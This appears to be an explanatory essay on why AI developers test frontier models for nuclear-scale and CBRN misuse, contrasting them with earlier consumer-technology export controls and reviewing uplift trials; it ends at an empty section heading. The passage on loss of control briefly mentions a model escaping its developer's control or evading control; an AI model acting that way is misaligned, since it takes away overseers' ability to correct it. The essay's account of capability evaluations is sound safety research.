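# Why AI developers treat nuclear-scale misuse as their problem when other consumer-technology companies do not

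## What does nuclear-scale misuse mean?

Nuclear-scale misuse is the deliberate use of a product to cause harm comparable to a nuclear attack, with or without a nuclear weapon. The risk comes up mainly with artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies that develop AI models, the trained software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them before release for the ability to help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and restrict them based on the results. Makers of other consumer technology, such as phones, search engines and social networks, have rarely done anything similar.

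People use "nuclear-scale" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the harm comes from a nuclear weapon that a model might help someone build or obtain. In the broad sense, "nuclear" describes only the size of the harm, so an engineered disease that killed a hundred thousand people would count. The broad sense includes the narrow one, and much of what AI companies do about weapons concerns non-nuclear ones.

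For example, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets the conditions for releasing a model. It has a main list of dangerous abilities that the company measures and prepares safeguards for, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The worst biological case on this list is a new pathogen that "could cause millions of deaths". Help with nuclear and radiological weapons is on a secondary list of abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. To get onto the main list, an ability must lead to harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Help with nuclear weapons probably fails the measurability test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote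 to meet its legal obligations, notes that much of the relevant expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

Writers outside the companies also discuss nuclear weapons alongside other catastrophic threats. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, begins *Catastrophic AI misuse* with the first nuclear test in July 1945, then names biological weapons as its greatest concern. It doubts that cyberattacks alone could threaten humanity's existence, and worries more that they could give someone access to a biological or nuclear weapon.

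### The scale in numbers

Estimates of deaths from the atomic bombings by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000 at Hiroshima and from about 40,000 to 70,000 at Nagasaki, or 110,000 to 210,000 in total. The ranges are wide because nobody knows exactly how many people were in either city when it was bombed. Both bombs were small by later standards, and a modern warhead over a large city could kill many more people, so tens of thousands of deaths from one event is the low end of nuclear scale.

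A pandemic can kill far more people than the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021, at least seventy times the toll of both bombs. This is the main reason people who worry about nuclear-scale misuse focus so much on biology.

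### The levels that companies and laws use

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous abilities in its AI models. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies' safety frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To write such a framework, a company has to decide how much harm is enough to matter, and companies' answers vary a great deal.

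OpenAI uses two thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a high one so that the worst risks get the most attention, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower one that follows California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Enacted in September 2025, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, among other duties. Its wording here comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines catastrophic risk without any number and declines to adopt a statutory definition. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025) from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had figures close to California's.

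| Document | Term | Harm to people | Harm in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "severe harm" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "systemic risk" | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" |
| SB 53, in the copy at AGORA | "catastrophic risk" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" |
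| xAI, August 2025 (since replaced) | "catastrophic malicious use events" | "more than one hundred deaths" | "over $1 billion in damages" |
| Anthropic, general definition | "catastrophic risk" | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | no figure |
| Anthropic, threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "catastrophic harm" | "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | no figure |

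Every level in the table that has a number is well below the harm of a nuclear attack. Fifty deaths is less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for Hiroshima, and terrorists have killed more than fifty people in many attacks with ordinary explosives. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, would reach OpenAI's level of "thousands". Only Anthropic's two definitions, which have no numbers, describe harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or greater.

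These figures lend some support to the complaint that the word "nuclear" inflates what companies are guarding against, but they are minimums. A pathogen that killed ten million people would also meet a threshold of more than fifty, and a low threshold doesn't show which of the cases above it a company fears most. The thresholds also depend partly on how laws are drafted. Legislators changed California's while considering the bill. One California State Assembly committee analysis gives more than 100 people, and another, written after late amendments, gives the more than 50 that became law.

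Some developers are changing these documents. xAI has replaced its framework with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which describes the danger from weapons as someone "potentially seriously injuring people, property, or national security interests". OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Constantin's August 2026 report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of preparing a new model for release.

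### Frontier models and how the public reaches them

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating a letter, correcting a computer program and explaining a chemistry paper, without its developer having built it for each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it eventually loses that status as more capable models appear.

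A statute needs a firmer definition, and SB 53 uses computing power. It counts a model as a frontier model if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used for later modifications. This threshold is easy to state, but computing power is only a stand-in for ability. The legislature acknowledged this in the act, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

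Most people reach a frontier model, which runs on the developer's computers, through an app or a website. Businesses often use a programming interface instead, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Someone using a shop's help page may therefore be using a frontier model without knowing it. In both cases, every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can refuse the request, close the account, or run a classifier that automatically labels conversations as harmful or benign. It can also give different customers different abilities. For example, xAI reserves the right to offer its full functions only to trusted parties, and to give consumers on mobile apps different features from sophisticated businesses.

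Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model privately and alter it. The developer cannot monitor those conversations or cut off a user by closing an account.

### What counts as help

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Laws and company policies group these weapons together, but the four types differ enormously in how many people they could kill. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones for that reason.

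Much of the knowledge behind these weapons is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The biology that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer can't remove the harmful use without damaging the legitimate one. Companies sometimes use the term loosely. xAI writes that it trains its models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", presumably meaning only the harmful uses, since the literal phrase would also rule out much ordinary chemistry.

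Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone working from books and a search engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and that a model raises this to 3 in 10,000. The uplift is 2 in 10,000. People who work in laboratories rely not only on information but also on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience and that written instructions do not fully convey. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between a model that gathers public information and one whose help resembles talking to an expert and lets a novice fix what has gone wrong.

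Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources already allow. In the simplest case it is

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of people who try, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and H is the harm from one success. If 1,000 people tried, the invented numbers above would give 0.2 extra attacks. If each attack killed 100,000 people, that would be 20,000 extra deaths on average, even though the most likely outcome is still that nobody succeeds. This is how a small uplift can matter when the harm is of nuclear scale. The formula leaves out the possibility that a model also tempts more people to try, or makes a successful attack worse, and either would raise the figure.

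Marginal risk depends heavily on what p₀ includes. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline already includes some help from chatbots. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer in California therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk if only one of them counts the rival's chatbot among existing tools.

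### Misuse and models that act on their own

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. If a model caused a disaster nobody had asked for, for instance by escaping its developer's control, that would usually be called loss of control, which company frameworks generally treat as a separate category. SB 53 includes both expert-level help towards a CBRN weapon and a model's evasion of control under "catastrophic risk", but lists them in separate clauses.

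The line between misuse and a model acting on its own is a little blurred. SB 53 also has a clause for serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human supervision. Someone could order such an attack in one sentence and then leave the model unsupervised. The clause would apply because of the missing supervision, but the attack would still be misuse, since a person wanted it and used the product to get it.

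Chatbot developers treat that kind of deliberate harm as their own concern, which is odd given that they distribute chatbots like any other consumer software. People download an app or open a website, and pay a monthly fee or nothing at all. Some of the developers also offer older consumer products. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is on METR's list, and so are Microsoft and Amazon. Yet chatbot developers employ weapons specialists, and it's hard to think of a photo-sharing app whose makers do the same.

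## How did earlier consumer technology deal with weapons of mass destruction?

Consumer technology has always been subject to some rules about weapons of mass destruction, usually defined as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Governments have applied these rules, or similar ones about conventional arms, to music software, satellite navigation receivers, a games console and a desktop computer. Most of the rules came from export control law, which limits what companies may send abroad and to whom.

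### The iTunes clause

Apple's *Software License Agreement for iTunes* bars users from using the music player for anything US law prohibits, including the "development, design, manufacture or production of missiles, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons". When the security writer Schneier (2010) drew attention to the clause in *Terrorists Prohibited from Using iTunes*, his readers mostly made jokes. One guessed that Apple had copied the wording from the licences for its other software, where it makes a little more sense because someone could plan a weapon on a Mac.

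The clause comes under the heading "Export Control". *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), written by an official at the US Department of Commerce, explains the history of the law behind it. In the 1970s the government realised that weapons programmes could use ordinary goods that needed no export licence. In the early 1980s it responded with "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item rather than on what the item is. At first they covered only nuclear uses. Then the United States discovered that Iraq had used unsophisticated dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and in March 1991 the White House (1991) announced wider rules.

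Under these controls, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to believe, that an item will be used for such a weapon. The government publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls at the Commerce Department, still prohibits unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, the same weapons that Apple's clause lists. Apple's lawyers probably wrote the clause to help show that the company had never knowingly supplied a weapons programme.

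There doesn't seem to be any public record of Apple enforcing the clause. The licence ends automatically if a user breaks its terms, but Apple has no obvious way to find out whether a user is building a missile. Apple still uses nearly the same wording in the licences for its operating systems.

### GPS receivers

Manufacturers built the limit on GPS receivers into the product itself. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, can guide missiles as well as hikers. In 1987 several governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* describes as an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. The worry about GPS grew after the 1991 Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* reported a concern that potential adversaries had seen how American forces used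 GPS and might be planning to exploit it themselves.

The United States put GPS receivers built for very high speeds and altitudes on its Munitions List, its list of military goods under State Department export control. The list published by the Department of State (2002) includes receivers designed to work "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". An airliner flies at about half that speed and two-thirds of that height, so the rule barely affected ordinary customers. Manufacturers kept their products off the list by programming them to stop giving positions beyond the limits. According to *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a page by the tracking-equipment company Raveon, one Trimble receiver resets continuously when it exceeds the limits, until it is back within them.

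The Trimble receiver stops working above either limit, but the 2002 rule applied only to receivers that worked beyond both. A research balloon drifting slowly at 80,000 feet would therefore lose its position, even though the rule was not aimed at balloons. The law also did not restrict American buyers. A mailing-list post by Adamsc (1996) quotes a receiver's specification sheet, which lists versions for customers in the United States that worked at up to 25,000 knots, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

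The rule still exists in a narrower form. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), a presentation from the Commerce Department's space office, lists a control on airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second (about 1,170 knots). The typical consumer receiver is in a lightly controlled category.

It's hard to know how much the limit slowed any missile programme, since a country that can build a long-range missile can probably build a receiver too. But the limit was unusually well designed, because a receiver can detect the dangerous use without any information about its owner. It already calculates its own speed and height, and a missile flies faster and higher than almost anything a civilian owns.

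### A games console and a desktop computer

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000. Japan's trade ministry first required a special export permit because the console contained encryption technology, according to Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, and in April it added restrictions because it believed that weapons makers could adapt the components for missile guidance. DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again as Japan restricts export of Playstation*, which relayed reports from the Kyodo news agency, called it the first games console to face such controls. The ministry had put the console and its memory card in a category for conventional weapons, so the controls were not strictly about weapons of mass destruction.

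The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* listed penalties of up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. But Sony expected to get its permit, and the ministry simplified the procedure within days of the news. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." Sony began selling the console in the United States that October.

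The American government restricted exports of fast computers because it worried they would help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles. In December 1990, White House press secretary Fitzwater announced that the president had approved several exports of powerful computers on condition that the buyers used them only for peaceful civilian purposes. The Commerce Department measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded the limit for more than 50 countries, and Apple could not sell it there until January 2000, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000).

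Apple complied with the rule and then used it in its advertising. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* reproduces a commercial in which Apple claimed that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and called PCs with Pentium chips "harmless". President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but it had not yet taken effect. The restriction lasted about four months, according to TechJunkie.

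The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In September 1993 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. By 2002 the export limit was 195,000 MTOPS, a thousand times the original 1993 figure, although the two figures did not have quite the same legal function. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* describes a January 2001 change that let companies export computers above 6,500 MTOPS to a large group of countries without individual licences. Critics doubted that the controls worked at all (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and some also objected to MTOPS as a measure. The computing-power threshold in California's SB 53 could go out of date in much the same way.

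### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their communications from US intelligence. The link to weapons of mass destruction was indirect, since officials worried about missing evidence of a plot, not about supplying a part for a bomb.

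Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in the export version. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, so the export version was far easier to break by trying every key. To enforce the rule, federal investigators spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

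The State Department distinguished between software and writing about software. In 1994 it allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a disk. Critics thought the distinction absurd, since anyone could type the printed code into a computer. It made some sense as a rule about products, because code on a disk is closer than code on a page to a product that encrypts messages.

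Export controls on encryption loosened as online shopping and banking came to depend on it. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began to let companies export most retail encryption products after a review. By 2002 the only cryptographic systems on the Munitions List were those designed or modified for military use.

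### Bomb-making instructions online

In the 1990s, Americans debated whether to restrict bomb-making information itself. In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach bomb-making or distribute instructions if the person intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime. The Senate approved the proposal unanimously in June 1995, but negotiators from the two houses of Congress removed it from the final bill and ordered a study instead. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) records a speech in which Feinstein complained that negotiators had removed it again in 1996. They removed it once more later in 1997.

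In a quick search of the Library of Congress, the Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and other weapons. One website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the information came from respectable sources, and one bomber in Kansas admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about a murder investigation. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet.

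The department concluded that anyone could easily get detailed instructions for a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but its evidence is much stronger for bombs than for weapons of mass destruction. It named a few books that "purport" to explain nuclear weapons. It also knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, roughly half of which came with sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. But it knew of no device with a nuclear yield that anyone had built from published information.

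Even for ordinary bombs, the study found good evidence that criminals used published instructions but very little about how much the instructions helped them, which is called "uplift" in discussions of AI. The number of bombings in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI had not tried to find out whether published instructions were responsible. Finding a manual in a bomber's house also doesn't show that he would have failed without it.

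The department still recommended a law, because existing ones had gaps. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement to commit the crime, and a charge of aiding and abetting requires that the helper wants the crime to succeed and that someone commits it. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, generally prevents the government from punishing people for publishing true information that they obtained lawfully, even if the information is dangerous. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, the government had given up trying to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The department thought a law could survive if it applied only to people who had a criminal purpose or knew that someone else had one.

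Congress passed such a law in 1999. As Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) sets out, it creates two offences:

- teaching someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, with the intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence
- giving a particular person such teaching or information while knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence

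The 1999 law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. It applies to companies as well as individuals, and to internet posts as well as books. It would rarely apply to a search engine or social network, though, because the company neither wants the attack nor knows what one user among millions is planning. Section 230, passed in 1996, separately protects online services from much of the liability for what their users post. In 2019 prosecutors used the 1999 law to charge an American soldier who had sent bomb-making instructions over social media, and he went to prison, but they did not charge the platforms.

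### How platforms measure abuse

Large platforms do have their own rules against instructions for making explosives. But they judge how well they are controlling abuse largely by how common it is. The usual measure is prevalence:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views

Companies estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules, by having reviewers check a random sample of views. Meta's first figure for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. YouTube's figure for all content that broke its rules was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 for the last quarter of that year. Prevalence is a sensible measure for insults, spam and other harms that grow with the number of people who see them. It is more informative than a count of deleted posts, which can rise simply because users are posting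 more abuse.

Prevalence, the share of all views that go to prohibited content, barely reflects very rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post containing usable instructions for a biological weapon gets 100 views on a service with 100 billion views in a quarter. Its prevalence is one in a billion, so deleting it would make no visible difference to the company's figures. Reviewers checking a random sample of views would almost certainly miss it too. If p is the prevalence and n is the number of views in the sample, the chance of missing every bad view is (1 − p)^n. Getting that chance down to 5% requires a sample of about 3/p views, which is about 3,000 for hate speech at one view in 1,000 and about three billion for the weapon instructions.

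Meta has already had a mild form of this problem with terrorist content on Facebook. Its samples contained too few examples to estimate the content's share of views properly, so it has published only an upper limit, such as five in every 10,000 views.

Prevalence also leaves out the size of the harm, which a larger sample would not fix. One view of an insult counts the same as one view of the weapon instructions. A company could multiply each view by its expected harm, much as the formula for marginal risk does, but the result would then depend almost entirely on guesses about a few extreme cases, making it a poor way to track a moderation team's work from quarter to quarter.

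Platforms rely on prevalence for some content, but they try to remove every copy of known images of child sexual abuse, however rare, by matching uploads against a shared database of digital fingerprints. Some do the same for terrorist videos. This matching only works on material that somebody has already identified, so it doesn't help with new text.

### What the rules had in common, and an exception

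Apart from the platforms' own rules, nearly all of these restrictions came from governments. Apple and the GPS manufacturers were complying with the law or protecting themselves from it. Each product rule also covered only one narrow function, such as finding a position at missile speed or doing arithmetic quickly.

None of the products supplied expertise. A GPS receiver could help guide a missile only for people who had already built one, and a Power Mac could simulate a nuclear explosion only for someone who already had the physics and the software. The customers who worried officials were mostly foreign governments with their own engineers, so it made some sense to block exports of a product while allowing it to be sold freely at home. That approach would make much less sense if officials were worried about unskilled people anywhere, including in the United States.

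The main exception is the catch-all controls, which aren't limited to a narrow function and can apply to almost anything a company exports. Nilsson noted that more than 95% of American exports are goods, software and technology that appear on no control list, and the catch-all rules mainly affect these. The rules also cover expertise, because they forbid Americans to knowingly assist a foreign weapons programme. Encryption had a similar rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, the 2003 index of Commerce regulations, still has a section on technical assistance by Americans. So governments had long understood that both ordinary products and advice could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

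But catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows or suspects about a particular customer. A company shipping a machine to a named laboratory can ask questions and look for warning signs. Apple could hardly do that for everyone who downloaded a free music player, so in practice the rule became a licence term that few people read. The 1999 law on bomb-making instructions also depends on what someone intends or knows. Neither rule requires a company to find out what a stranger could learn to do from a general-purpose product before releasing it.

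## What can an AI model add that a search engine cannot?

The most common objection to testing whether chatbots can help with weapons is that the information is already public. The Department of Justice concluded in 1997 that this was true of bomb-making, and much of the biology that worries AI developers comes from scientific journals. AI models learned this information from the same kinds of sources. If a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would have found, it adds almost no risk, and its developer has little more reason to employ weapons specialists than Google had in 2005.

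People who take the risk seriously mostly accept that the facts are public. They argue that an attacker needs more than facts, and that a model can supply some of the rest. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments to measure how much a model helps. They give one group an AI model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how well each does a task.

Google now puts AI-written summaries above its search results, so the two main trials of 2026 had to keep those summaries from participants who were supposed to work without AI. The trials therefore compare AI models with a search engine as it worked before chatbots.

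### How a model could help

A search engine finds pages that match the words a person types, so someone who has never heard of a technique can't search for it by name. The person also has to judge which pages are reliable and put the information together. A model accepts a description of the goal in everyday language and combines material from many sources into one answer.

This advantage should shrink once someone has the right document, and there is a little evidence that it does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with models did better on seven. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same (53% with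 models and 58% without). But some models refused to answer questions in that set, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

A model can also fit its advice to the user. Published instructions are written for readers with certain equipment and training, and a beginner who lacks either has to work out what to change. With a model, the beginner can describe the equipment they have, ask what to do next, and ask what unfamiliar words mean. An expert could give the same help, but most people don't know one, and someone planning an attack would have to worry that the expert would call the police.

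Much laboratory work consists of finding out why something failed. A search engine helps only if somebody else had the same problem and described it in similar words, whereas a model can examine a description or photograph of the failed attempt and suggest causes. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to models raised by 37 percentage points the share of novices' answers that corrected a major error, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 67. They used an AI model to count these answers.

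A model differs most from a search engine when it does part of the job itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models write instructions for a laboratory robot. In three experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly assembled pieces of DNA. Someone with the robot can use such a script without understanding it or having steady hands.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

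Sceptics reply that nearly all of this is still text, and that what amateurs lack is tacit knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes in this the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require, and argues that people acquire them from hands-on mentorship. If so, a better-written explanation from an AI model won't help amateurs much.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on judgement that designers pass on to each other in person. They thought that if designers stopped working for long enough, the world could in a sense "uninvent" the weapons, even if the documents survived. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, so weapons programmes depend on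 specialists. Even states that invested heavily rarely got the results they expected. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working biological weapon in the early 1990s.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey reply that people exaggerate how much of this skill cannot be put into words, and that some of it is just detail nobody wrote down. They point to people without formal training who did complex technical work, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives for a 2011 attack. They also questioned three models from late 2024 and judged that the models could accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

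Brent and McKelvey make a good case that tacit knowledge isn't a fixed barrier, but they don't show that a novice could get past it. They judged the models' answers as text, and nobody followed them in a laboratory. Explosives are also an imperfect comparison, because biological agents can die if someone handles them badly. On the other hand, the history of state programmes may make biological weapons look harder than they would be for a terrorist. Armies wanted weapons they could store for years and rely on in battle, whereas someone trying to start an epidemic might need to succeed only once.

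The barrier also changes with technology, and Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded it. A video, for example, can show a beginner what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument, which a printed page conveys badly. This makes it hard to work out from first principles how much a chatbot could add, so the experiments are a better guide.

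### The first trials

The earliest controlled trials asked people to write plans, which experts then graded. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. RAND ran one of these trials with models from the summer of 2023 and published the results in early 2024. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time). However, the sample was tiny, and the teams used ordinary versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

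OpenAI published its own trial around the same time. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all access to the internet, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither improvement was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for having measured many outcomes. This correction reduces the risk of mistaking a fluke for a real effect, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. GPT-4 may therefore have helped a little, at least with answering questions.

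By 2025, written trials were showing larger gains from AI. Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, the ratio was 1.70. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually good plans could have changed the averages a lot, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The ratios also don't show how good the plans were. After a trial of an earlier model, Anthropic wrote that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

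Researchers had also begun running very small laboratory trials. Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence that a model improved their performance. In a ten-person trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, participants with a model did somewhat better, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger laboratory trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous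 requests.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with models 5.2% did, and in the internet group 6.6% did. News reports could fairly say that AI had provided no significant uplift, but the percentages represent very few people:

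- 5.2% of 77 is 4 people.
- 6.6% of 76 is 5 people.

The two groups differed by only one person who finished. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. Even if models had really doubled the success rate, with 10 people finishing in the model group and 5 in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. With 5 successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

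Novices with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as novices without them (4 of 77 against 5 of 76), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making a novice about a quarter as likely to finish, or more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, but the observed rates were only 6.6% and 5.2%.

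The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%. This analysis uses more information than the nine successes alone, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis.

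Other results also suggested modest help. 53 people with models succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 42 without, and the group with models did so about six days sooner. People with models also made more progress on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

But the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants had a working laboratory stocked with the right materials and did the tasks separately. An unaided terrorist's chances of success would therefore presumably be far lower than the trial's 6.6% success rate.

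### Biology problems on a computer

The trial by Zhang and colleagues came out in the same month as Active Site's and seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They recruited 57 novices. Ten had no science background and answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and they mostly did one longer task each, either with models or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

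With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models, which is still a large effect. The effect was also statistically clear, with an interval for the odds ratio from 2.63 to 6.87.

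In one trial, novices scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting with AI models and 5% without them. Experts with the internet scored 22%. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices would therefore often have done better by copying the best model's answer, and a more skilled user would have gained more from the models than the trial measured.

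Only ten people answered most of the trial's written questions, and some participants had experience testing models, unlike a typical novice. A few also found some of the questions online, where the answers could have been too. These problems make the exact figure doubtful, but they probably don't account for a gap this large.

### Amazon's trial and its rule for judging uplift

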